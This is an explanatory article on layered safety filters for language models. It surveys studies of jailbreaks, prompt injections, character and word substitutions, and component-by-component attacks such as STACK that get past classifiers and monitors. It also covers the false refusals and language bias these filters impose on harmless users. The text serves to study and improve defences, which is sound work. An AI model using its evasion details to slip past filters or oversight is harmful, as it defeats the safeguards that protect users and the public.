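An attacker needs only one way through a pipeline, so it matters which part is easiest to defeat. Published tests suggest that this is preprocessing in some products but not in others. Preprocessing is a plausible weak point because one fault there can cause errors in every filter that depends on it.

### What a second filter adds

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this multiplication as the whole case for layered defences, and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

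Now suppose both filters depend on one preprocessing step that fails on 5% of attacks and hides those attacks from both. Let s be the share of attacks on which the step fails, and m₁ and m₂ the filters' miss rates on the rest. The share that both filters miss is

P = s + (1 − s) × m₁ × m₂

which here is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or 5.95%. The table shows how various improvements would change that figure.

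| Change to the pipeline | Attacks missed by both (or all) filters |
|---|---|
| None | 5.95% |
| Add a third filter that also misses 10% | 5.10% |
| Halve both filters' miss rates, to 5% | 5.24% |
| Halve the preprocessing failures, to 2.5% | 3.48% |
| Remove the preprocessing failures | 1.00% |

Better classifiers hardly help in this example, because the shared fault causes 5 of the 5.95 percentage points. If the step failed on only 0.5% of attacks, the total would be about 1.5%, and the fault would cause a third of it. Roughly, a shared fault matters more than the classifiers once it occurs more often than they all miss the same attack. A small preprocessing fault therefore harms very good filters the most.

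In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten methods for making AI models safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases. Dung and Mai conclude that a method whose failures differ from the others' can deserve priority over a more reliable one.

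Filters can also fail together without any shared preprocessing fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the task. The paper also cites a test of programs written by twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

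Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect in software that checks an AI agent's actions before they run. The checks were 174 text patterns and several language models acting as judges. Of the test actions, 560 should have been blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
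| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the patterns combined with one judge count as about 2.1. In the invented example above, each filter alone misses 14.5% of attacks (5% from the shared fault and 9.5% from its own errors), so the pair counts as about 1.5 layers. Yang's two judges overlapped more than this pair, although both received the full text of every action. Some actions may be hard for any judge, but Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

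A check's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. An extra pack of patterns reduced the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist missed 85.7% of the bad actions on its own but caught a few that the judges had missed. These last figures count an action sent to a human reviewer as a miss. Counting it as a catch reversed five of Yang's other conclusions, but two judges still overlapped far more than a judge and the patterns did.

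### Attackers do not send average inputs

These percentages are all averages over a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can choose what to send. In the invented example, an attacker who knows which inputs defeat the preprocessing step will send only those, and every attempt will pass both filters even though the average over the test set is still 5.95%.

An attacker who doesn't know which part of the pipeline fails first can keep trying. The chance that at least one attempt passes grows with the number of independent attempts, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of segments in a long document. Ten attempts raise a 1% chance of passing to about 10%, and a 5.95% chance to about 46%. Real attempts are not independent, since ten versions of a request that a filter recognizes easily may all fail. But this calculation also ignores that an attacker can learn from each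 failure.

Yang's study did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and Yang warns that the results are not a "worst-case statement". The patterns added the most on average because their errors were almost independent of the judges' errors. But they can also be the easiest layer to evade on purpose, since anyone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, they missed 52.9% of the bad actions in a collection from an unfamiliar field.

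This arithmetic does not show whether preprocessing or the classifier is easier to beat. Preprocessing faults appeal to attackers because they are usually repeatable. For example, a scaling method treats every image of a given size the same way, so an attack that works once should work again. However, attackers can also find wording that misleads a classifier on many different requests.

### Changed characters and changed words

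Hackett and colleagues tested six commercial and open filters, and their results allow a rough comparison. Besides the character changes described earlier, they tried eight techniques that mostly replace important words with similar ones. Character changes mainly test whether a filter can handle unusual text, while word changes test whether it recognizes a familiar request in different words. Either kind of attempt succeeded if the filter labelled the altered text harmless.

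| Filter | Injections, characters changed | Injections, words changed | Jailbreaks, characters changed | Jailbreaks, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.44% | 2.76% | 73.08% | 12.66% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 87.95% | 14.76% | 91.67% | 35.58% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 71.98% | 62.91% | 60.15% | 12.98% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77.32% | 95.18% | 51.39% | 24.36% |
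| Protect AI, version 2 | 20.26% | 67.87% | not tested | not tested |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | not tested | not tested | 72.54% | 65.22% |

For prompt injections, the weakest part depends on the product. Meta's first Prompt Guard missed 70.44% of injections with changed characters but only 2.76% of those with changed words, so a developer using it should have repaired the text handling first. The second version of Protect AI's filter missed 20.26% and 67.87% respectively, so better normalization would not have fixed its larger problem, which was changed words. That filter already missed roughly 16% of unaltered injections, so changing characters added only about 4 points to its miss rate, while changing words added about 52.

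Results were more uniform for jailbreaks, where changing characters worked better than changing words against all five filters tested. Hackett and colleagues suggest that replacing a few words has less effect on jailbreaks because they are longer and more complex. The first version of Protect AI's filter was more vulnerable to changed words in injections but to changed characters in jailbreaks, so even a single product may not have one weakest part.

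The character changes were fixed in advance and used no information about the filter. The word changes used the filter's responses to choose which words to alter and to improve each attempt, but still did worse in most of the comparisons. However, at least two of the eight "word" techniques introduce spelling errors instead of synonyms, so their results partly reflect tokenization.

Replacing words can also change what a request means. One published example turns a request for sensitive information into a vaguer one, which a filter might reasonably allow. As with the character changes, the study gives no success rates against a target model, so the table compares only ways to get past a filter and doesn't show whether the model would then give a harmful answer.

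A high miss rate on text with changed characters doesn't prove that preprocessing is at fault, because a developer could fix the same failure by normalizing the text or by training the classifier on altered examples. The miss rate alone doesn't show which component would be better to change.

Participants in a 2024 contest tried to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were protected by written instructions to the model, a conventional program that filtered text, and a language model acting as a filter. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the successful methods into four classes and concludes that normalization would stop three of them. The fourth depends on meaning, so normalization would not affect it. Those three classes may not account for most of the successful attacks, because the fourth could have been the most common. In two of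 the three, the paper's examples disguise the model's reply, so the defence would have to normalize the output as well as the input before filtering it.

### A pipeline that failed at its classifiers

The STACK study is the clearest counterexample to the idea that preprocessing is always weakest. McKenzie and colleagues tested six filters around a target model, Qwen3-14B, which is an open model with 14 billion parameters. Each filter checked both the user's message and the reply. Four were purpose-built safety classifiers. The other two were general language models, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, which the researchers prompted to act as filters using instructions and a few examples.

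All the pipelines had thresholds that made them refuse 15% of harmless queries. The main test set, ClearHarm, consists of requests for seriously harmful information with no innocent use. An attack again succeeds if it gets an answer with the highest possible harm score past the whole pipeline. The table shows the results for an existing attack that rephrases requests persuasively, with up to 40 attempts per request.

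| Filter around the target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% |
| WildGuard | 64% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 1% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0% |

The last two Gemma-based results come close to a controlled comparison of classifiers. Google made ShieldGemma by further training Gemma 2, and the two share a tokenizer, so tokenization is unlikely to explain why the ShieldGemma pipeline failed 13% of the time and the Gemma 2 pipeline never did. On a second, less severe set of requests, they failed 24% and 12% of the time, respectively. The specialized training seems to have produced a worse filter for this purpose than written instructions did, although the instructions also differed.

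McKenzie and colleagues then designed an attack that targets the pipeline's components one at a time. It succeeded 71% of the time against the Gemma 2 pipeline, which had stopped every earlier attack on this test set. Both filters received the complete text and misclassified it, and the study identifies no preprocessing fault behind this result. The version they published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 reports the same figure.

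The 71% is the best result from four versions of the attack, which varied considerably. With other target models and the less severe requests, the best version still succeeded more than 30% of the time. The filters provided some protection, since the older attack succeeded 99% of the time without them. Part of that gap is because the additions that misled the filters also made the target model less likely to give a useful answer.

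A combination lock shows why attacking the components separately is effective. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can tell when each dial is right needs at most 30 tries. Similarly, the 71% result required the attacker to know which component had blocked each failed attempt. With that information, each extra filter adds to the attacker's work instead of multiplying it, even if the filters' errors on ordinary attacks are independent.

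The first recommended repair is therefore to hide which component refused. A developer could make all refusals look alike by having the target model write them. The time a refusal takes can also reveal which component refused, so McKenzie and colleagues suggest running every stage even after an early one has flagged the request.

Hiding this information does not stop an attacker who practises on a different pipeline. The researchers developed the attack on a pipeline they fully controlled, then used it on the Gemma 2 pipeline, where it succeeded 33% of the time. To defend against transferred attacks, they recommend keeping filters and closely related ones private, and training them on data that outsiders do not have. They also expect the transferred attack to fail against a filter that checks a reply while the model is still writing it, because of the order in which such a filter receives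 the text.

Hackett and colleagues found related evidence for keeping filters private. When they used Protect AI's public filter to decide which words mattered most, seven of their eight word-level techniques got more injections past Microsoft's hosted service, with success rates rising by up to about ten percentage points.

The experiment differs from commercial practice in some ways that favour the attacker and others that favour the defender. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) note in their plain-language summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, that production filters are probably larger and have had much more specialized training. However, the 15% refusal rate helped the defender. All the requests were in English, and most concerned weapons.

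The researchers also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by examining their components separately. Some involved the form in which content reached a filter and others its wording, so the results for commercial systems do not point to a single weakest part. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that the answers the researchers obtained were harmful and fixed some of the faults. Both have since released newer models and safeguards.

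### The same attacks on different judges

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested identical attacks on eight systems that companies might use as filters. Five were general language models from the GPT and GLM families, and two were Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The eighth, TypeSafe AI's Jev, returns probabilities for questions the developer sets in advance and generates no text. Most tests used 100 examples and counted how many correct blocks an attack overturned.

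For the GPT models, wording mattered much more than encoding or language. Rewording each harmful request to ask only for a general explanation overturned 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks and 54% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 15% to 28% for the GLM models and 9% for Jev. Translating the requests into Chinese overturned 8% to 14% of the blocks in each of the six systems. The most effective encoding trick overturned 10% of Jev's blocks, and homoglyphs overturned none.

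The large figures for rewording may overstate the problem. Li and colleagues point out that a general explanation may do little harm, so a judge that allows the reworded request is not necessarily wrong. They did not record what a target model would have answered. The GPT models also changed 5% to 8% of their decisions when given the same unaltered input again. That is too little to explain the rewording result but close to some of the smaller effects.

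Purpose-built classifiers had their own weaknesses. One added sentence that misdescribed an email's purpose made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. The same kind of sentence raised the share of injections that Prompt Guard 2 caught from 66% to 100%. Llama Guard 3 gave the same verdict each time it received the same unaltered email, so the whole effect came from the added sentence. That sentence was ordinary English, so the misses were not caused by a failure in text handling.

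Some filters missed many attacks that nobody had altered. On instructions hidden in the results of an agent's tools, the six generative judges and Jev-style systems in the comparison caught 95% to 98%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 30%. The two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 caught 64% and 11% after the researchers lowered its threshold, but would have caught none at the standard setting. Llama Guard 3 looks for harmful content, and Prompt Guard 2 for explicit attempts to override instructions, so neither was designed for every instruction in this test. Changing the preprocessing will not fix a mismatch between a filter and its task.

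The study tested the same attacks on different judges but did not deliberately vary the preprocessing. Each system still received the attacks in its own input format and split them with its own tokenizer, so the differences between systems may partly reflect preprocessing. However, tokenization seems unlikely to explain a 56% failure rate on plainly worded English.

### Filters before and after the model

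Xin and colleagues report the most favourable results for filters in their pipeline study. They tested ten kinds of jailbreak with six filters and seven target models, using 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. At least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak. They conclude that earlier research, which usually tested models without filters, exaggerated how well these attacks would work in practice.

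That conclusion needs the filters' false positive rates beside it. These are the results on ordinary requests, with no jailbreak applied.

| Filter | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 23% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 4% | 6% |
| OpenAI o3 used as a filter | 1% | 14% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% |

Prompt Guard let almost no jailbreaks through, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its low pass rates are not evidence that it can tell the two apart. The results for LlamaGuard and o3 are better evidence that filters can work. The harmless requests were deliberately close to harmful topics, so these false positive rates are higher than a service would see on everyday messages.

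One of the ten attacks disguises a request as program code. It is useful here because it changes the request's form, as a preprocessing attack does, and because the study reports the input and output checks separately. The table below shows the results with GPT-4o as the target model. The last column is the product of the two individual miss rates.

| Filter | Inputs missed | Replies missed | Both missed | Both missed if independent |
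|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 90% | 41% | 41% | 37% |
| LlamaGuard | 61% | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| OpenAI o3 used as a filter | 3% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

To within rounding, adding an input check to the output check did not change the share of attempts that OpenAI's moderation service missed. The same is true for GPT-4 Turbo and four open target models. The output check did better than the input check, probably because the model's reply stated more openly what the code had concealed. A fault in how a filter processes the user's message therefore need not make the output filter fail, so the 5.95% example is too pessimistic for pipelines that check both the input and the output. It would apply fully only if the reply were also disguised, or if both filters checked the same message.

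The o3 model recognized 97% of the disguised inputs without a separate decoding step. A sufficiently capable filter can therefore do some of the normalization itself, which makes it hard to distinguish a preprocessing failure from a classification failure. However, it cannot recover information that an earlier stage has removed, such as small print lost in downscaling.

"Missed" replies again include refusals and other harmless text. Without filters, the code disguise got a harmful answer from GPT-4o 71% of the time, so at most 29% of the replies were harmless. Since 41% of attempts passed both of OpenAI's checks, between 12% and 41% must have succeeded in full. The study's tables also contain some errors. For another attack on GPT-4 Turbo, the input check caught 57% of attempts, so at most 43% could have passed both checks, but the study reports 50%. Small differences between the study's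 pass rates should therefore carry little weight.

### The missing comparisons

No published study varies preprocessing and the classifier separately in one layered pipeline and measures how often an attacker obtains a harmful answer. The simplest version would need four pipelines around the same target model:

| | Ordinary classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary preprocessing** | Baseline | Effect of the classifier alone |
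| **Repaired preprocessing** | Effect of the repair alone | Effect of both together |

The fourth pipeline matters because the benefit of each improvement may depend on the other. Normalizing homoglyphs adds little if a stronger classifier already recognizes them. If scaling removes the text from an image before either classifier receives it, a stronger classifier helps only once the scaling is fixed.

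Existing studies vary either the preprocessing or the filter, but not both. The developers of the Polish filter described earlier kept the same classifier and added a normalization step, which reversed the effect of homoglyphs, but they tested it without a target model. McKenzie and colleagues compared different filters and measured whether attacks succeeded against the whole pipeline, but did not vary the preprocessing. The results cannot be combined because the Polish study counts changed labels, while McKenzie and colleagues count harmful answers.

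A fair test would also set every pipeline to the same false positive rate and give the attacker the same budget against each one. Hackett and colleagues' word techniques could adapt to the filter while their character techniques could not, and the STACK attack received far more effort than any character trick in these studies. Which part fails first depends on the effort needed to defeat each one, but none of these studies measures how many attempts or how much money it takes to get past each part of the same pipeline.

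There are no separate measurements of filter evasion to compare for image scaling or language identification. Researchers outside the large AI companies cannot easily fill these gaps for commercial systems because they cannot replace the preprocessing.

Testers will also have to check their own preprocessing. In the first run of Li and colleagues' translation experiment, Jev resisted Chinese requests much better than the language models, with 8% of its blocks overturned compared with 23% to 38% of theirs. But the translating model had silently refused to translate 43% of the requests, and the difference disappeared once the researchers had translated all of them.

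## Designs that close the gap, and what they cost

A developer can limit the damage from preprocessing faults without knowing which stage will fail first. They can give the filter and the target model the same input, build the filter from the target model's own computation, check replies as well as messages, or require a person's approval for sensitive actions. All of these leave some attacks possible, and most have drawbacks for honest users.

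### One processed input for both components

In the notation used earlier, the filter receives p(x) and the target model receives q(x). A shared design computes a single processed version, c(x), so that

verdict = f(c(x))  and  answer = m(c(x)).

If the shared step deletes an invisible instruction, the filter can't detect it, but the model can't follow it either. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives code that deletes tag characters before the text reaches the model. AWS's guardrail product can block messages that contain these characters but doesn't remove them. In some programming languages, the fragments left after one deletion can combine into a new invisible character, so the AWS code for Java repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. In separate guidance, AWS tells developers of AI agents to clean inputs in their own application code,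 as one defence among several.

Text has to be normalized before any check that depends on it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a ten-stage monitor for text that an AI agent sends out. It normalizes the text first, so that the other nine stages examine the same version, and it runs lossless steps before lossy ones. However, it treats zero-width and tag characters as having no legitimate use, although Persian spelling uses zero-width characters and the Scottish flag emoji uses tag characters. Even its supposedly lossless first step therefore discards some meaning.

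Sharing the processed text with the model also makes normalization errors more serious. An error in the filter's copy alone can at worst cause a wrong verdict, but if the pipeline also normalizes the model's copy, "2⁵" becomes "25" in the question the model answers. *Unvalidated Trust* suggests inspecting both the original and the normalized text, and raising an alert if normalization has removed control characters. Checking both versions would let the model keep the original, but it requires a second check and would raise some alerts on harmless text. The paper also recommends logging every character that normalization removes or replaces, and testing whether the filter's tokenizer handles unusual characters the same way as the target model's.

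The filter and the target model can still split the same text into different tokens. A developer who runs the target model can avoid this by using that model as the filter, an option *SelfGrader* (2026) describes. Both stages then use the same tokenizer and input limit, but every message needs an extra run of a large model.

A small separate filter still accepts less input than the model it protects. Zhou and colleagues contrast Prompt Guard 2's window of 512 tokens with GPT-5.1's 400,000, which is nearly 800 times as large. A shared input also can't help when a filter receives the full request but misclassifies it, as both filters did in the most successful STACK attack.

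### Filters that read the target model's activations

As noted earlier, a probe can't split text differently from the target model, because it works on that model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simplest kind calculates a risk score for each token:

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h holds the activations at one token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

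A probe also takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate filter would need about 8 billion.

Anthropic reached its current design, described at the start, in several steps. Attackers got past the previous generation's separate input and output filters by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. An "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the prompt, made both tricks harder but cost 50% more to run. Anthropic then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and later replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe.

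The company paid outsiders to attack each version. It counted a serious vulnerability when one attack method got the target model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 |
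|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. The 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious vulnerabilities at the previous generation's rate, and one or two at the two-classifier system's rate. Finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. The comparison is also uncertain because the systems protected different models and Anthropic replaced half of the questions between rounds.

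In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 study. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Anthropic found for its newer implementation of that design, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. The summary reports that the new system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the first generation. It also reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86%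 to 4.4%, but gives no matching figure for the new system. These classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their refusal rates would probably be higher if they covered more subjects.

The second-stage classifier receives only the exchanges the probe flags, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so the two do complement each other on flagged exchanges.

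### Identical tokens do not guarantee a correct verdict

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how a filter can receive every token the model does and still miss an attack. The paper tested several probe designs on requests for help with cyberattacks, some short and others placed inside very long prompts built from whole code repositories.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
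|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the scores of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Takes the highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Adds up the highest single-token scores | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |

The first probe failed because it averaged over the whole prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. The third probe gave too much weight to a few tokens, and a prompt that long nearly always contains some with high scores. The second and third probes also differ from the first in other parts of their design. Another probe handled long prompts well after training on them, but that training cost 22 times as much.

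Attacks rewritten to disguise their purpose were harder to catch. The second probe in the table, which the team chose for further experiments, missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a filter, missed 21%. The team checked that the target model's answers to the rewritten requests were harmful. The team concludes that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

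Activation-based filters can cover images too. In Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), image patches and text tokens enter the target model as one sequence, and the filter scores positions along it. The filter therefore works from the image at the size the model receives, which would remove any mismatch in resizing between the two. The paper reports no test with image-scaling attacks. On eight collections of image-and-text requests, PGuard's best version had an average F1 score of 0.741, compared with 0.474 for Llama Guard 4, a separate filter. On text requests, it matched the best separate filters.

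PGuard's false positive rates on text are much higher than Anthropic's. Its versions flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of ordinary harmless text queries, but only 0.1% to 0.6% of those with images. Part of the difference must come from scope, because PGuard screens for 29 categories of risk.

Using a probe as a filter requires access to the target model's internals, which a company that builds a product on another company's hosted model usually lacks. A probe also depends on the activations of one model, so a developer who changes the target model has to train a new probe.

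### Checking the reply

An output filter can catch a harmful answer even when the input filter missed the request, but a November 2026 study of the Jev classifier shows that the benefit depends on which replies the output filter checks.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared three pipelines on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions containing alarming words. The first pipeline had no filter. The second blocked any prompt with a risk score of at least 0.5. The third, a tiered filter, blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and let through those below 0.3. For scores in between, the target model wrote a reply, and Jev then decided whether to release it.

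| Pipeline | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The tiered filter refused far fewer harmless prompts than the plain input filter because its blocking threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, not because it added an output check. When the researchers removed that check and kept the other settings, refusals of harmless prompts fell further, to 1.6%, while the share of harmful prompts answered rose only to 6.5%. With the input filter alone and a threshold of 0.765, the system also refused 4.0% of harmless prompts but answered 4.6% of harmful ones, fewer than with the original tiered filter. Retuning the tiered filter's thresholds reduced its share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9%, but this advantage over the input filter disappeared when the researchers chose thresholds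 on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

Reviewing replies can both help and hurt. The input filter blocked "What is suicide?", while the tiered filter released the model's harmless answer. Both filters rejected a question about choking an opponent in judo; the tiered filter did so because the reply also scored as harmful.

The study tested undisguised, standard prompts on a very small target model with 1.5 billion parameters. "Answered" means only that a reply reached the user and contained no standard refusal phrase. One of the researchers read 40 such replies from the unfiltered model and judged 34 harmful and six safe. A more capable model might refuse more of the prompts, or give more dangerous answers to the rest.

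The tiered design is vulnerable to preprocessing attacks because a fault can make a harmful message look harmless. The message then scores below 0.3, and the pipeline releases the reply unchecked. Even with undisguised prompts, 11 of the 40 harmful prompts answered under the tiered filter had skipped the output check because of a low score. A developer who wants protection from input faults should therefore check every reply. Anthropic's probe does this with little extra computation because it runs throughout the exchange.

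### Approval for sensitive actions

An agent that can delete files or send messages can do damage before anyone reads its reply. In an example from AWS, a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, and an invisible instruction in the email makes the assistant delete the whole inbox as well. If the software required the user to confirm the deletion, the user could stop it whichever stage had failed. Trail of Bits recommended such confirmation as a defense against image-scaling attacks, but it also limits prompt injections that don't involve images.

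Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the requirement for user approval, because an instruction that misleads the model could also cause it to skip asking. The user also needs to see exactly what will happen. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends showing invisible characters in generated code and database queries as visible codes before anyone approves them. Otherwise, a person may approve one command while the computer runs another, which is a parser differential between human and machine.

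Asking users to confirm actions does nothing against a jailbreak in which the user wants the harmful text. It also interrupts people, and frequent prompts may teach them to click "yes" without reading. Neither AWS nor Trail of Bits reports a test of how often users notice a dangerous request. Some developers instead use an automatic guard that checks each action before it runs, which avoids the interruptions but again relies on a classifier that can be wrong.

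### What honest users lose

Such guards can treat people differently depending on the language they write in. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* tested 19 guards on the same agent actions and translated only the user's request. The table shows how the rates of some verdicts changed, in percentage points, when the request was in Amharic instead of English.

| Guard | Harmless actions blocked | Attacks caught |
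|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −1.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Medium-sized guards mostly became more suspicious, while some smaller ones missed more attacks. Gemini hardly used the request, so its verdicts did not change, even when the researchers withheld the request altogether. Amharic was the only language in the study with a non-Latin script and also one of the two rarest, so the results can't show whether script or rarity caused the errors.

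Averages also understate the effect on individual users. When one request was translated into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps, up from 12%, which would have made the agent almost useless to someone making that request.

Hand-written rules can fail in the same way. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, a filter for payment agents was tested on 50 harmless texts, and two of its false alarms came from a rule for Hebrew commands that matched ordinary policy text. *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found that refusals of harmless tasks were concentrated in particular combinations of model and language. Some of those refusals were in English although the user had written in another language. The tasks were wrapped in text that imitated an attack, so ordinary requests may be refused less often.

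Cleaning text has milder but more widespread effects. Removing tag characters turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. Mastra warns that its text normalizer may delete emoji that contain control characters unless the developer chooses to preserve them. Deleting accents can make different words look the same.

The evidence on dialects comes mostly from earlier stages of AI development. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that the filters used to select training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. It also cites a study that found reward models, which score answers during training, to be about 4% less accurate on such text. These findings are a reason to suspect that safety filters have similar faults, but they don't measure how many speakers a safety filter wrongly blocks. Language identifiers also often mislabel text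 that mixes languages, but no published test counts the harmless messages that a pipeline rejects as a result.

The added cost and delay depend on the filter's design. Anthropic found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the model by about 25%. PGuard added between 0.8% and 2.3% to the total processing time of a 122-billion-parameter model. An output filter that needs the complete reply makes the user wait until the model has finished writing. PGuard scores the reply as the model writes it. Of the unsafe replies it detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the reply, but the user may already have read the text before the flag.

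For images, a shared input means choosing between keeping detail and limiting computation. In the café example, giving both components the filter's small version removes fifteen-sixteenths of the model's pixels and makes the opening hours the traveller asked about unreadable. Giving both the large version requires the filter to process 16 times as many pixels. Area scaling doesn't avoid this choice, because averaging pixels can't preserve print that is smaller than the new pixels. The 2020 tests of image repairs provide little evidence about this loss, because they involved naming objects, which requires much less detail than reading small print.

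### What a fair test would include

A test should include attackers who respond to the defence. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) defines an attack as adaptive only if the attacker's method queries some version of the filter while building the attack and uses the resulting score or verdict. Retrying after the target model refuses does not count. The definition covers attackers who practise on their own copy of a filter and those who can query the deployed one, and a developer needs to know how the pipeline performs against both.

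The repair should also be tested on attacks that its developers had not seen. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) shows how much this matters, in tests on a model that chooses among named options. Attack success was judged by the model's choice, not by whether it gave a harmful answer. Unicode tricks succeeded 34.9% of the time with no repair, 23.7% with a text cleaner fixed in advance, and 1.5% with a cleaner designed with knowledge of the attacks. The informed cleaner also raised the success rate of an unrelated family of attacks from 21.6% to 26.6%.

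Testers can measure what each stage contributes by switching the stages off one at a time. With four stages, this takes five versions of the pipeline, including the complete one. Testing every combination would take 16 versions but would also reveal stages that matter only together. Cognetti and Krishnamachari reduced the testing needed by storing every reply and its risk score, which let them reconstruct the tiered filter without its output check. This shortcut works for changes to a filter's thresholds, but not for changes to a shared preprocessing stage. Those changes alter what the target model receives, so the model has to answer again, and an adaptive attacker has to start over against the new version.

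Harmless controls should resemble the attacks in form. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each kind of disguised request with an innocent use of the same form, such as a question about why web addresses encode a space as "%20" or a request for help pronouncing Chinese written in Latin letters. A filter that blocks both members of a pair has learned to recognize the form instead of the harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does the same for subject matter, for example by pairing requests to commit arson with questions about investigating fires.

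The controls must also go through the same steps as the attacks. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of hidden messages in AI-generated text, applied each repair to every text, and then only to texts that a detector had flagged. The first condition measures the repair itself, including its damage to clean text, and the second measures what users would experience.

Each script needs enough harmless test messages to reveal rare errors. If a filter flags none of n harmless messages, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, or 60,000 for ten scripts. The 250 harmless prompts in the Jev study could at best have shown a rate below about 1.2%. Small random effects can also look like bias against a language. The study of agent guards controlled for this by adding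 a harmless space to some requests and running the commercially hosted guards three times on the same input.

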